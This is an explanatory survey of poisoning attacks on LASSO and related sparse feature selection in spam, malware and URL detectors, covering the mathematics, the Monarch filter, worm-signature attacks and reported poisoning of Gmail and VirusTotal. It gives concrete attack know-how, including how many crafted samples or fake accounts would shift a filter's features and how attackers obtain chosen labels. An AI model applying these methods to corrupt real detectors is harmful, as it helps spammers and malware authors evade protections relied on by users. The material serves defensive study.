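# Poisoning attacks on feature selection by LASSO and related sparse regression in security systems

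## Sparse regression, feature selection and training-data poisoning

Feature selection means choosing which measurements a machine-learning model should use. A feature is one measured property of an item, such as how often a keyword occurs in a PDF file, and a detector of malicious files may start out with thousands of them. LASSO, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", is the best-known method for choosing features while fitting the model. Builders of spam, malware and intrusion detectors use such methods to reduce the number of features. Many of them retrain their detectors on data that outsiders can influence, so an outsider can try to change which features are chosen by adding records to the training data. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) tested this attack on a detector of malicious PDF files in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* and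 found that LASSO's choice of features became close to random with poisoned samples making up less than 5% of the training data.

Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give the usual reasons for selecting a small set of features: better predictions, cheaper and faster models, and a clearer understanding of the process behind the data. They also sort the methods into three families. A filter picks features before training, without regard to the model that will use them. A wrapper trains the model on different subsets of features and keeps the subset that predicts best. An embedded method picks features during training.

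Wrappers can be slow because they retrain the model for every subset of features they try, and a hundred features have about 10³⁰ subsets. An embedded method such as LASSO needs only one fit for each setting of its penalty. LASSO selects features by solving a single convex optimisation problem. This also helps attackers, because anyone who knows the problem can work out how its solution changes when the data change.

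### The linear model and its penalties

Suppose there are n training samples and d features. The vector y holds the labels, say +1 for a malicious file and −1 for a harmless one. The matrix X has one row for each sample and one column for each feature, and x_j is the column of feature j. A linear model gives each feature a weight w_j and predicts Xw. It usually also has a constant term, which drops out if one first centres the labels and columns on zero. The residuals, r = y − Xw, are the differences between the labels and the predictions.

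Ordinary least squares picks the weights that make the sum of squared residuals smallest. With more features than samples this fails to settle on an answer: infinitely many weight vectors fit equally well, and Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, points out that some feature will always have a positive weight in one of them and a negative weight in another. The remedy is to add a penalty on the size of the weights. LASSO minimises

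½‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and λ, the penalty strength, sets how heavily they count. Robert Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced the method in another form, with a ceiling on ‖w‖₁ in place of the penalty. The two forms are equivalent, in that each ceiling has a λ that gives the same solution, though which λ it is depends on the data.

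Ridge regression is older and penalises the squared weights:

½‖y − Xw‖² + ½λ‖w‖₂²

where ‖w‖₂² is the sum of the squares. The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie (2005) proposed in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, mixes the two in a proportion ρ between 0 and 1:

½‖y − Xw‖² + λ(ρ‖w‖₁ + ½(1 − ρ)‖w‖₂²)

Unlike the ridge penalty, penalties with an absolute-value part can set weights exactly to zero. Moving a weight from 0 to 0.01 increases the LASSO penalty by 0.01λ but the ridge penalty by only 0.00005λ, so ridge keeps weights small but gives almost every feature some weight. To select k features with ridge, a designer has to rank them by absolute weight and keep the top k. LASSO normally selects all features with non-zero weights, though a designer can also cut that list off at k. Penalizing the number of non-zero weights would be the most direct way to get a short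 list, but the resulting problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. The LASSO penalty is the closest convex substitute.

Published values of λ need converting to a common scale before they can be compared. Xiao and colleagues average the squared loss over the n samples, as does scikit-learn's widely used *sklearn.linear_model.Lasso*, which calls the penalty strength alpha. In both cases, λ in the notation above is n times the stated value, so a stated 0.01 with 300 samples is λ = 3. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, omit the ½ in front of the squared loss, so their value must be halved. Averaging also means that λ grows when an attacker adds samples. If the detector's owner keeps the averaged setting at 0.01 and an attacker adds 15 samples to the 300, λ rises from 3 to 3.15, which alone may remove features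 that were only just in the model.

### When a feature enters the model

Fit LASSO without feature j and call the residuals of that fit r. Now give feature j a small weight t and leave everything else alone. The objective changes by

−t(x_j·r) + ½t²‖x_j‖² + λ|t|

For a tiny t the middle term is negligible. With t of the right sign, the first term lowers the objective by |t| times |x_j·r|, and the penalty raises it by |t| times λ. The move pays only if |x_j·r| is greater than λ. So feature j has zero weight as long as

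|x_j·r| ≤ λ

and this is the entry condition. The product x_j·r measures how closely the feature tracks what the other features have failed to explain; for columns of equal length it is proportional to the ordinary correlation, and "correlation" is the convenient name for it.

If adjusting a feature's own weight cannot bring it into the model, adjusting several weights at once cannot either, because the objective is convex and the penalty is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight. Here r has to come from the fit without feature j, because in the final fit no feature has a correlation above λ and every selected feature has a correlation of exactly λ, as the optimality conditions that Ryan Tibshirani sets out require.

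The condition is easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated with each other and each column has length one. The other features then have no bearing on feature j, its correlation with r equals its correlation with y, and the LASSO weight is that correlation pulled towards zero by λ, or zero if it does not reach that far. Tibshirani and Wasserman, in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, give this formula along with the one for ridge, which in the notation above divides each correlation by 1 + λ. Take λ = 2 and three features with correlations of 5, 2.5 and 1.9:

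| Feature | Correlation with y | LASSO weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 3, after a shift of 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

LASSO selects two features before the shift and three after it. One added record is enough to produce the shift. Leave the constant term aside and let the record have the value 0.2 for the third feature, zero for the other two, and the label +1. It adds 0.2 to the third correlation and nothing to the others. (It also makes the third column slightly longer, so the weight comes out at 0.096 rather than 0.1.)

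Features in real detectors are usually correlated, which makes LASSO's selection easier to change. Suppose two features are near-duplicates, with unit-length columns whose product x₁·x₂ is 0.9, and their correlations with y are 5 and 4.6. With λ = 2, LASSO on the first feature alone gives it a weight of 3. This leaves 4.6 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.9 for the second, which is below λ, so the second stays out even though its own correlation with y is more than twice λ. If the two correlations are swapped, a change of only 0.4 in each, the second feature gets the weight of 3 and the first drops out, so the selected set changes completely. Ridge keeps both features, with weights of 1.33 and 1.14 before the swap and the reverse after it. The elastic net with ρ = 0.5 also keeps both, with weights of 1.49 and 1.13 that reverse in the same way. This is consistent with Zou and Hastie's claim that strongly correlated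 features tend to enter or leave the elastic net model together.

In 1996, Robert Tibshirani presented LASSO as a method with "the stability of ridge regression", in contrast to best-subset selection, where small changes in the data can give a very different model. This is partly true of LASSO's weights, which move continuously as the data change. In the three-feature example, the third weight rises only from 0 to 0.1. But if a security system discards unselected features, even a small change in a weight can change which features it uses. With near-duplicate features, the weights themselves swing widely. The survey *Feature Selection* (2016) treats instability as a familiar problem of selection methods in general, and warns that with few samples and many features, a small perturbation of the training data may change the result entirely.

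LASSO can select different features even when the data are unchanged. Ryan Tibshirani gives an example with five samples and ten features in which two algorithms, both run at λ = 1, return different solutions that fit the data equally well, one with four features and one with three. He shows that such ties have probability zero when the feature values come from a continuous distribution. This guarantee does not cover keyword counts, which are whole numbers, but that does not imply that ties are common with them.

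### The attacker

Poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a system learns. It differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves training alone and disguises a malicious item so that the trained detector lets it through. Xiao and colleagues adapted a scheme from earlier work on attacks against classifiers and clustering, which describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and applied it to feature selection.

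An attacker whose goal is to violate availability wants the detector to err as much as possible in general, and so tries to force the selection of whatever features give the largest error on new data. An integrity attack is quieter. It changes the selected set only slightly, so that the system otherwise works normally, and the change helps particular malicious items through later. A spammer might keep the filter from selecting words that her messages need, or a malware author might push it towards features that he can alter in his files at no cost. The scheme also asks how specific the attack is: it is targeted if the attacker is after a particular set of features, and indiscriminate if any will do. (Xiao and colleagues list violations of privacy as well, where the attacker learns about users from the selected features, but they call these very speculative.)

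An attacker may know the training data, how the system computes features, and the selection algorithm. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all three. One with limited knowledge has not seen the training data and instead collects surrogate data from the same source. For malware, the source might be honeypots, which are machines deliberately left vulnerable so that malware will infect them. Even an attacker with limited knowledge is assumed to know the full feature set and the algorithm, and few outsiders would know both about a commercial product.

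The attacker's capability depends on how many samples they can inject and what values and labels those samples can have. The limit on values matters because larger values can have more influence on training. In the three-feature example, the added record shifted a correlation by its feature value times its label, so a value of 20 instead of 0.2 would have made the shift a hundred times as large. Squared loss does not limit this effect, and Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker who could add unlimited keywords could influence training arbitrarily, so they cap the keyword counts. Attackers often can't set labels directly. If the owner labels incoming files with an anti-virus program, the attacker has to build samples that the program will label as the attack requires.

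### Two nested problems

The attacker cannot set the weights directly. All she can do is choose data, wait for the learner to refit, and see how well the new model serves her purpose. Write D for the clean training set and A for the injected samples. The learner solves the inner problem:

w(A) = the weights that minimise ½‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖₁ on D and A together

The attacker solves the outer one:

choose A, within her capability, to maximise the score W(w(A))

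Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem. The score W represents the attacker's goal, the range of A represents her capability, and her knowledge determines what she can use for D. If she has only surrogate data, she simulates the refit on that, and the owner's real refit will give somewhat different weights.

For their availability attack, Xiao and colleagues score a model by its average squared error on the attacker's copy of the clean data, plus the penalty term. The injected samples are used to refit the model but are left out of the score, because the detector will not have to judge them later. The score has no term for which features are selected. The attack aims to increase error, and a change in the selected features is either a means to that or a by-product.

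The score is hard to maximize because w(A) has no simple formula. Xiao and colleagues use the optimality conditions to avoid the slow process of trying many samples and refitting for each. At the solution, the correlation between each selected feature and the residuals is exactly +λ or −λ. The same equations must hold after an injected sample moves slightly and the learner refits. Differentiating them gives a system of linear equations for the rate at which each weight changes, and those rates determine which direction to move the sample to raise the score fastest. The algorithm moves the sample a step in that direction, pulls it back if it has left the permitted range, refits, and goes on to the next sample. It cycles through all the injected samples until the score stops improving.

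The derivation assumes that the conditions change smoothly, which is true for LASSO only while the selected set stays the same. A kink occurs whenever a feature crosses the entry condition, and an attack on selection has to cause these crossings. Li and colleagues note more generally that the LASSO conditions are not differentiable where a weight is zero, so they replace the inner problem with a smooth approximation.

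The learner's inner problem is convex, so the learner finds a best fit. The attacker's outer problem is generally not convex, so gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum. Xiao and colleagues describe the perfect-knowledge attack as a way to estimate an upper bound on the damage. Strictly, an attack found by gradient ascent gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, since a better search might find a more harmful attack.

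The same two-level form covers quite different attacks. Li and colleagues study an attacker who sees the whole dataset and alters existing labels or feature values rather than adding samples, within a budget for the total change. The attacker chooses some features to promote and others to suppress. The score rewards large weights on the features to promote and small weights on those to suppress, and it penalises changes to the remaining weights so that the owner is less likely to notice. The learner's inner problem is still plain LASSO.

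## Security systems that use sparse selection, and who can reach their training data

An attacker can poison a detector's choice of features only if the detector selects features during training and its training set includes records from outsiders. Filters for malicious web addresses meet both conditions, and a detailed description of one such filter has been published, including the value of its regularization penalty.

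These filters start with a huge number of features because they treat every piece of text as a separate feature. A web address, or URL, breaks into tokens at its dots, slashes and dashes, and each distinct token in the training data becomes a yes-or-no feature. Words in emails, keywords in files and the permissions that Android apps request can become features in the same way. Ma, Saul and colleagues (2009), in *Beyond Blacklists*, classified websites without visiting them. They used the text of the URL and facts about the host, such as how recently someone had registered the domain, which gave them between 30,000 and 55,000 features per data set. Their main model was logistic regression, which turns the linear score x·w into a probability that the site is malicious. They added the LASSO, or L1, penalty because it selects features automatically and makes the model easier to interpret.

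### Monarch

Grier, Ma and colleagues applied the same kind of model on a far larger scale in *Design and Evaluation of a Real-Time URL Spam Filtering Service* (2011). Their system, Monarch, checks URLs for spam, including scams, phishing pages and malware, as users post them to services such as Twitter. Thomas, who helped build Monarch, describes it in *The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse* (2013).

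Monarch opens each URL in a modified Firefox browser and records the page's text and links, any redirects and pop-ups, the server's headers, and the network addresses involved. It then cuts all the text into tokens. A token in a redirect counts as a different feature from the same token in the page's text. This produced 49,960,691 features, of which a single page typically has only 1,000 to 1,500. The learner minimises

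Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ xᵢ·w)) + λ‖w‖₁

where xᵢ holds the features of page i and yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for anything else. The first term takes the place of LASSO's squared loss, and the penalty is the same.

Because the data are too large for one machine, Monarch splits them into shards and trains in 100 rounds. In each round, the machines work through their shards and propose changes to the weights. Monarch averages the proposals, then pulls every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, as LASSO did in the three-feature example. (About 100 numeric features are exempt.) This left Monarch with 98,900 features, or about one in 505:

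| Kind of feature | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the page's HTML | 20,394,604 | 50,288 |
| URLs requested while the page loads | 9,017,785 | 15,372 |
| Server headers | 8,850,217 | 9,019 |
| Links on the page | 5,793,359 | 10,659 |
| Redirects | 2,040,576 | 4,240 |
| Network routing | 6,723 | 352 |
| All kinds, including those not listed | 49,960,691 | 98,900 |

Thomas wanted a model that would fit in memory, train quickly and be easy to interpret. Selection did little to speed up individual decisions, because Monarch spent 5.46 of its median 5.54 seconds per URL visiting the page and looking up its addresses, and 0.002 applying the model. The savings came in training, where 50 machines have to exchange their weights in every round. With these features, Monarch classified 90.78% of test pages correctly. It wrongly flagged 0.87% of legitimate pages and missed 17.6% of spam.

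Monarch's settings also show how few samples a token needs to enter the model. In logistic regression, the size of a sample's residual is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. For a yes-or-no feature, the correlation with the residuals is therefore the sum of these probabilities over the spam pages that contain the token, minus the sum over the other pages that contain it. As with LASSO, the token stays out unless this correlation exceeds λ in size. Thomas sets the amount subtracted in each round to 10η/m, where η is the learning rate and m the number of shards. The averaging step multiplies the data's pull on each weight by the same η/m, so the two factors cancel and λ in the formula above is about 10. (It is only about 10 because each machine also adjusts the weights as it goes through its shard.)

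A single page can add at most 1 to the sum, so a token that occurs on ten or fewer pages can't enter the model. This probably explains much of the reduction from 50 million features, since most web text is rare. Outside a short list of trusted sites, 95% of the hostnames in Monarch's data appeared at most ten times. An attacker could bring in a new token with 21 pages in a training set of 400,000 if they all had the same label and the model otherwise gave both labels equal probability, because each page would then add one half. The token's weight would be barely above zero, and the attacker would need more pages to make it large enough to change decisions. Unlike an attacker on LASSO with its squared loss, this attacker cannot use extreme values to reduce the number of pages needed, because neither the feature nor the residual can exceed 1.

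### How widely filters use such models

Monarch was a research system that handled 638,000 URLs a day. Twitter would have needed it to handle about 15 million, which Thomas estimated would cost $22,751 a month. He reports that the link-shortening service bit.ly was using a similar technique by 2013 and that Twitter was using URL features to detect abuse, but he does not say whether either used an L1 penalty.

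In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) of Google lists a reputation system, a large linear classifier and a deep-learning classifier among the parts of Gmail's spam filter, along with "a few other secret techniques". So in 2018 the filter still used a linear model alongside a neural network. Bursztein does not explain how the linear model gets its features, and a large linear model is not necessarily sparse.

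Spammers have meanwhile made individual tokens less useful. *Boosting URL detection with syntactic features in spam emails* (2025) describes spam URLs with randomly generated paths and parameters, which make each URL new and therefore absent from blacklists. It explores detecting these URLs by the structural patterns that the generating software leaves behind. The random strings wouldn't help a model like Monarch either, because a token that never recurs can't meet the entry condition. But patterns can also be features, and a designer with thousands of candidate patterns has the same reasons to select among them. These accounts don't show how many current detectors use an L1 penalty to do so.

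### How outsiders' data gets into training

Monarch needs regular retraining, so its owner cannot rely on a single clean data set. When Thomas trained the model only once, its error gradually rose over the following weeks, whereas retraining every four days kept the error roughly constant. Of the features taken from the initial URLs in email spam, 77% disappeared within 15 days. The owner also cannot substitute data from another service, because a model trained on email spam missed 98.9% of Twitter spam, and one trained on Twitter spam missed 88% of email spam. Each service therefore needs a steady supply of its own recent data, most of which comes from strangers. The fast turnover may also help an attacker hide, because an owner who is used to seeing the selected features change has less reason to find a change suspicious.

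Monarch was trained on three sets of URLs. Email providers supplied 1.25 million from their spam traps, which are addresses set up to attract spam. Another 567,784 came from Twitter and appeared on at least one of five blacklists. Monarch treated both sets as spam. About 9 million Twitter URLs that no blacklist had flagged served as examples of legitimate pages. Anyone who can email a spam trap or post on Twitter can therefore put a page of their own design into the training data.

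Choosing the label is harder, and how hard depends on which label the attacker wants. Pages are labeled "legitimate" by default if they stay off the blacklists. Thomas cites earlier studies in which blacklists missed between 40.2% and 98.1% of spam, and he acknowledges that some of his legitimate examples are probably spam. Monarch checked the blacklists again later, so the attacker's page has to stay off them for some time. To get the spam label, the attacker has to get the page into a spam trap or onto a blacklist. Ma (2010), in *Learning to Detect Malicious URLs*, lists manual reports, honeypots and web crawlers as the sources of blacklists, and outsiders can supply data to all three.

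If an antivirus program assigns the labels, an attacker who needs the label "malicious" can start with a file the program already recognises as malicious and add the features she wants to promote. For the label "harmless", she can add features to an ordinary file, as long as the additions don't set off an alarm. She can test either file against antivirus software first. Bursztein describes underground services that check files against all the common products. These services exist to help malware escape detection, but they would also show a poisoner which label her file is likely to get.

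The other limit is volume. Twitter users posted about 22.5 million tweets with URLs a day, and over two months Monarch crawled fewer than 1% of them. A training run then used about 4% of the crawled pages. To get 21 pages labelled as legitimate into one run, an attacker would need about 600 of her URLs to be crawled, which would take roughly 80,000 tweets. Thomas describes a much larger operation in December 2011, in which unknown attackers sent 440,793 tweets from 25,860 fake accounts to disrupt discussion of the Russian election. At their rate of 17 tweets per account, 80,000 tweets would take about 4,700 accounts. Thomas later bought accounts from underground sellers at a median price of four cents, so 4,700 would cost under $200. This rough estimate assumes that crawling and sampling are random, that Twitter does not suspend the accounts first, and that the model scores the pages near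 its decision threshold. If the model already classifies a page as legitimate with confidence, labelling it as legitimate has little effect.

Changing most of the selected features would take much more. Xiao and colleagues needed just under 5% of the training data, in an experiment on far fewer samples, and 5% of Monarch's training set is 20,000 pages. An attacker who used only legitimate pages, which make up four-fifths of the set, would need about 6% of that class, or some 1.5 million tweets a day for as long as the owner collects data. The spam class is easier to influence because it has only 80,000 pages in a training run and spammers already write nearly all of them. The same 20,000 pages would be a quarter of that class. A very large campaign might supply that many, all correctly labeled as spam.

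### The worm-signature precedent

Correct labels do not stop this kind of attack. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) demonstrated this against Polygraph, a system that learns to recognise worms, which are programs that spread between computers by exploiting a flaw. From a pool of suspicious traffic and a pool of innocuous traffic, Polygraph learns signatures, which are sets of byte strings, or tokens, that a filter can use to recognise a worm's traffic. One of Polygraph's learners keeps every token that occurs in all the suspicious samples, and the filter blocks any traffic that contains all of those tokens. This learner thus selects features while it learns, but by a much cruder rule than LASSO's.

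A worm has to contain certain strings or the exploit will not work, but its author can add whatever else he likes. In the first attack he picks α useless tokens and puts each of them into each copy of the worm with probability p. After s samples, a given token has appeared in all of them with probability pˢ, so about αpˢ useless tokens end up in the signature. A new copy matches only if it happens to contain every one, and so the signature misses a share of

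1 − p^(αpˢ)

of new copies. Take 400 tokens and p = 0.99. After 100 samples, about 146 of the tokens are in the signature and it misses 77% of new copies. After 500 samples fewer than three are left, and it misses under 3%. The learner does recover, but the worm spreads in the meantime. Newsome and colleagues calculate that a worm which Polygraph could otherwise have stopped at 0.5% of vulnerable machines would reach 33% of them. The author can also tune the attack: the value of p that does most damage at s samples is e^(−1/s), which is 0.99 for 100 samples.

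Improbable Research's *Dropped red herring attacks* (2014) reprints their description of their second attack, which uses no randomness. At first, every copy of the worm carries all the useless tokens, so the learner includes them all in the signature. The attacker then leaves one token out of new copies, and the filter lets them through because it requires every token. Once the learner has samples without that token, it can remove the token from the signature, but the attacker can then leave out another, and with 400 tokens he could do this 400 times.

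An earlier attack on Polygraph, by Perdisci and colleagues, relied on getting harmless traffic into the suspicious pool. Newsome and colleagues point out that a defender can prevent this by checking whether each sample takes over the software it reaches. Their own attacks pass that check because every sample is a real worm. *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) later set lower bounds on how long any learner that extracts patterns in this way needs to find a correct signature when an adversary is working against it.

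LASSO and its logistic version are less brittle than a rule that requires every token. They sum the weights of the selected tokens, so a spam page that lacks one of them may still score as spam. An attacker could try to make a useless token displace a useful one. Suppose a spammer temporarily adds his own token to every page that contains a word he needs for his sales pitch. The two features are then near-duplicates, and if his token also appears on some other spam pages, the model may give the token the weight and drop the word. He can then omit the token and keep using the word. This combines the worm attack with the near-duplicate example of the previous section. It would work less well if other spammers used the same word without the token, because the word would then correlate with spam even when the token was absent.

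### Recorded attempts

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked the spam filter SpamBayes in the laboratory. They made it useless by controlling 1% of the training messages, and a more focused version stopped a victim from receiving particular emails.

There is also evidence that attackers try to poison working systems. According to Bursztein, some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as not spam, and Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. These attackers changed the labels on messages themselves with the feedback button, so they didn't need to get someone else to assign the label they wanted. Bursztein doesn't report how much any of the attempts changed the filter. He advises owners to limit how much of the training data a small group of users or network addresses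 can supply, so that an attacker would have to control more accounts.

The other case concerns VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through many antivirus engines and shares the results. In December 2020, keithmanville (2020), in *added VirusTotal case-study*, added the case to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning kept by the US research organisation MITRE. According to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had submitted many samples of it within a short time. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, all the samples had the same compile time, and someone had used a tool called "metame" to produce mutated variants of an original file. Some variants would not run but were still classed as the same ransomware.

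The detail that matters most to a poisoner is that these files got the right label even when they were broken. A training sample needs only the right label, so a poisoner can change it more freely than working malware, which has to keep the code that does the damage. But the evidence that this was poisoning is weaker than in Gmail's case. Nobody has identified the submitter, and neither account shows that a detector learned anything wrong from the files.

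Neither attack is known to have targeted feature selection. The Gmail attackers wanted the filter to accept their messages and did not need to know how it chose its features. If Gmail's linear classifier selected features during training, enough false reports could have changed the selection as a side effect, possibly without the spammers or Google noticing.

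## Adding one chosen feature to a LASSO model with a few injected samples

An attacker can make LASSO select a feature of her choice by injecting a batch of identical, very simple records. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2020) worked out how many records this takes and how much it helps the attacker to see the training data first. Unlike the two-level attacks described earlier, this attack needs no gradients or search over possible samples.

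### How many rows it takes

Each injected sample is a row with the value 1 for the target feature j, the value 0 for every other feature, and the label 1. Call it a unit row. Suppose LASSO has left feature j out, so that its weight is zero. The model then predicts 0 for a unit row, because every feature it uses has the value 0 there, and the row's residual is 1. The row adds its feature value times its residual to each correlation, which is 1 for feature j and 0 for every other feature. The other weights also stay where they were, since none of them affects how well the model fits a unit row. After k unit rows, feature j remains outside the model only as long as

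|x_j·r + k| ≤ λ

Take λ = 20. A feature with a correlation of 3 needs 18 rows, because 17 would bring it to exactly 20, where its weight is still zero. A feature at 16 needs 5. If the correlation is negative, the attacker gives her rows the label −1 and pushes it down past −20. A feature at −16 then also needs 5 rows, but it would need 37 if she used the label +1 by mistake. Deng and colleagues prove that λ − |x_j·r| rows are enough, though when this is a whole number it takes one more, as in the example. (They multiply both the squared loss and the penalty by 2/n, which leaves λ on the scale used here.)

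An unselected feature's correlation is at least −λ, so an attacker who injects more than 2λ unit rows will get her feature selected regardless of the rest of the data.

A feature that has only just entered has almost no influence. Suppose there are 300 clean samples, the target feature has mean zero and variance 1, and it is uncorrelated with the selected features. Its weight after k rows is then

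(x_j·r + k − λ) / (300 + k)

For the feature at 3, injecting 18 rows produces a weight of 0.003, and injecting 100 produces 0.21. The weight never reaches 1, the value at which the model would fit the injected rows perfectly. If the owner uses LASSO only to choose features and then trains a different model on them, a weight of 0.003 is enough, because the second model can give the feature any weight.

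### When the owner rescales the loss or the data

The count of 18 rows assumes that λ stays fixed and that the owner leaves the columns unchanged, but many owners change both. If their software averages the loss, then with 300 samples and λ = 20, each unit row adds 1 to the target's correlation but also raises λ by 0.067. If the averaged penalty setting, λ/n, were 1 or more, each row would raise λ at least as much as the correlation, and no number of unit rows would get the feature selected.

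Owners also often standardise the data, which means shifting each column to mean zero and dividing it by its standard deviation. If they do this again after the injection, the unit rows have raised the averages of both the target feature and the labels to k/(n + k). Subtracting these averages reduces the gain in correlation from k to kn/(n + k). Rescaling affects the other features too. Their columns have gained nothing but zeros, so their standard deviations have fallen, and dividing by a smaller number stretches them. After 18 rows the stretch is 3%, and a feature at 19.5 that the attacker never touched would pass 20 if λ stayed fixed and the feature was uncorrelated with the rest. With 300 clean, standardised samples, the counts are:

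| What the owner does when refitting | Rows needed from 3 | Rows needed from 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps λ fixed and leaves the data alone | 18 | 5 |
| Averages the loss, so λ grows | 19 | 5 |
| Keeps λ fixed and re-centres the data | 19 | 5 |
| Keeps λ fixed, re-centres the data and rescales the features | 18 | 5 |
| Averages the loss, re-centres the data and rescales the features | 20 | 5 |

These differences are small because the attacker adds only a few rows to the existing 300. Standardising matters much more for rare features. A keyword that occurs in one file out of a hundred has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so in a large training set the value 1 becomes about 10 after rescaling. One injected file with that keyword then has about the same effect as ten unit rows.

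### Why the owner has to limit the size of records

A row with the value B for the target feature and the label B adds B² to the correlation. With B = 5, one row adds 25 and raises the feature's correlation from 3 to 28. If the owner accepts only the labels +1 and −1, the row adds B, and one row with a value of 18 is enough to add the feature to the model. Without a limit on values, a single sample can therefore move a LASSO estimate arbitrarily far, so LASSO's breakdown point, the smallest corrupted fraction that can do this, is 1/n for n samples. Deng and colleagues therefore limit the size of injected rows. They note that the owner could enforce the limit by clipping (cutting back) any record that exceeds it.

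Their main definition allows the absolute values in a row to sum to at most 1. Read strictly, this limit includes the label, which rules out unit rows because their feature value and label sum to 2. The best permitted row would then have a feature value and label of one half each and add only a quarter as much as a unit row, so the two features in the example would need 69 and 17 rows. The proofs apply the limit only to the feature values, which permits unit rows.

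### What the attacker gains from seeing the data

Deng and colleagues define the attacker's knowledge through two games. In both, the attacker knows the selection algorithm, the number of rows she may inject, and the probability distribution of the training data. In the data-oblivious game, she writes her k rows before the owner draws n training samples from the distribution. In the data-aware game, the owner draws the samples first and shows them to her. In both games, the owner then runs LASSO with and without the injected rows, and the attacker wins if the two sets of selected features differ. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) draw the same distinction for statistical problems in general, and separate what an attacker may corrupt from when she may do it.

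The data-oblivious attacker doesn't know the particular training sample, but she still knows the distribution it was drawn from, including which features are truly relevant. Xiao and colleagues' attacker with limited knowledge has a surrogate sample from the same source instead.

A feature is k-unstable on a data set if LASSO leaves it out but adding k permitted rows could make LASSO select it. A distribution is resilient if no set of k rows, fixed in advance, changes the selected set on more than a small share ε₁ of the data sets drawn from it. Suppose a distribution is resilient but, with a high probability ε₂, a data set drawn from it has at least one unstable feature. The data-aware attacker can look for that feature and succeeds with probability ε₂. The data-oblivious attacker must choose her rows before seeing the data set, so she succeeds with probability at most ε₁. Choosing the rows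 at random does not help her, because the average success rate over several choices cannot exceed that of the best choice.

Theorem 3.1, the main result, states that such distributions exist for LASSO. For any number of injected rows k and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂, there is a regression problem with Gaussian data in which

- LASSO on clean data selects exactly the relevant features with high probability,
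- every data-oblivious attacker wins with probability at most ε₁, and
- some data-aware attacker wins with probability at least ε₂.

One could set ε₁ to 1% and ε₂ to 99%.

The proof relies on the large number of irrelevant features. Their values are Gaussian noise, independent of each other and of the residuals, so each feature's correlation with the residuals is Gaussian with mean zero. Suppose its standard deviation is 3.5, λ = 20, and the attacker can inject five unit rows. A feature is unstable if its correlation is beyond 15 in either direction, which has a chance of about 1 in 55,000. Among 250,000 irrelevant features, four or five are unstable on average, and the chance of at least one is 99%. Without an attack, LASSO has only a 0.3% chance of selecting any irrelevant feature, because the correlation would have to be beyond 20.

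The data-aware attacker can see which feature is close to being selected and uses all five of her rows on it. The data-oblivious attacker has to guess both the feature and the sign of its correlation, and she succeeds about once in 110,000 attempts. Spreading her rows over five features would lower her chance to 1 in 7 million, because each feature would then need to have a correlation above 19 already. Deng and colleagues prove more generally that spreading the rows doesn't help a data-oblivious attacker.

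The proof can use as many features as necessary because the theorem does not fix their number. A detector with 5,000 features and otherwise the same numbers would have an unstable feature only 9% of the time, and an attacker injecting five rows would usually gain nothing from seeing the data.

The kind of limit on records matters even more. If the absolute values in a row can sum to at most 1, a row that gives one feature the value 1 must give all the others 0. But the paper's definition of resilience limits only each individual value, and these Gaussian data are not resilient by that definition. An attacker could give all 250,000 irrelevant features the value 1 in each of her five rows, raising each feature's correlation by 5. In the example, she would succeed about 90% of the time without seeing any data, and fail only when no feature was close to the threshold on the positive side. A limit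 on each value, like Xiao and colleagues' cap on keyword counts, is more natural for a detector of malicious files, because a file can contain many different keywords.

### An earlier guarantee

LASSO also has some protection against attackers who see everything. *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments* (Smith and Thakurta, 2013) studies stable feature selection as a way to protect privacy. An algorithm is differentially private if its output hardly depends on any single record. If changing a few records can't change which features LASSO selects, the owner can publish the selection without revealing much about any one person. The same stability protects the selection against a few malicious records.

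Deng and colleagues restate the guarantee with λ = 4σ√(n log d), where σ now stands for the size of the noise in the labels. It assumes that noise gives no irrelevant feature a correlation above λ/2 and that overlap with the relevant features adds at most λ/4. Every irrelevant feature is then at least λ/4 short of entering. The relevant features also have to be distinct enough from one another, and their weights large enough, for LASSO to find them. No k added rows with values between −1 and 1 can then change the selected set, provided that

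n ≥ 4s⁴k²(1 + 1/ψ)² / (σ² log d)

where s is the number of relevant features and ψ measures how distinct they are.

Under this condition, with ten relevant features among 5,000 and σ = 1, the owner needs at least 4,700 training samples to be safe from one injected row and 470,000 to be safe from ten. With a hundred relevant features, being safe from even one injected row requires 47 million samples. Because n has to grow with the square of k, a hundred times as much data protects against only ten times as many rows, so the share of poisoned data that the theorem covers shrinks as the training set grows.

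According to Deng and colleagues, the unit-row attack shows that this guarantee is tight, meaning that a much stronger one is impossible. This is correct for the dependence on n and d, since the number of rows the guarantee covers and the number the attack needs both grow with √(n log d). Under these assumptions, the attack needs between λ/4 and about λ rows. However, the guarantee is not shown to be tight in s, because the attack needs at least 2s² times as many rows as the guarantee covers, a factor of 200 for ten relevant features. Some of this gap may be real, because the guarantee also covers rows with large values in every feature, which can also disturb the weights of the relevant features.

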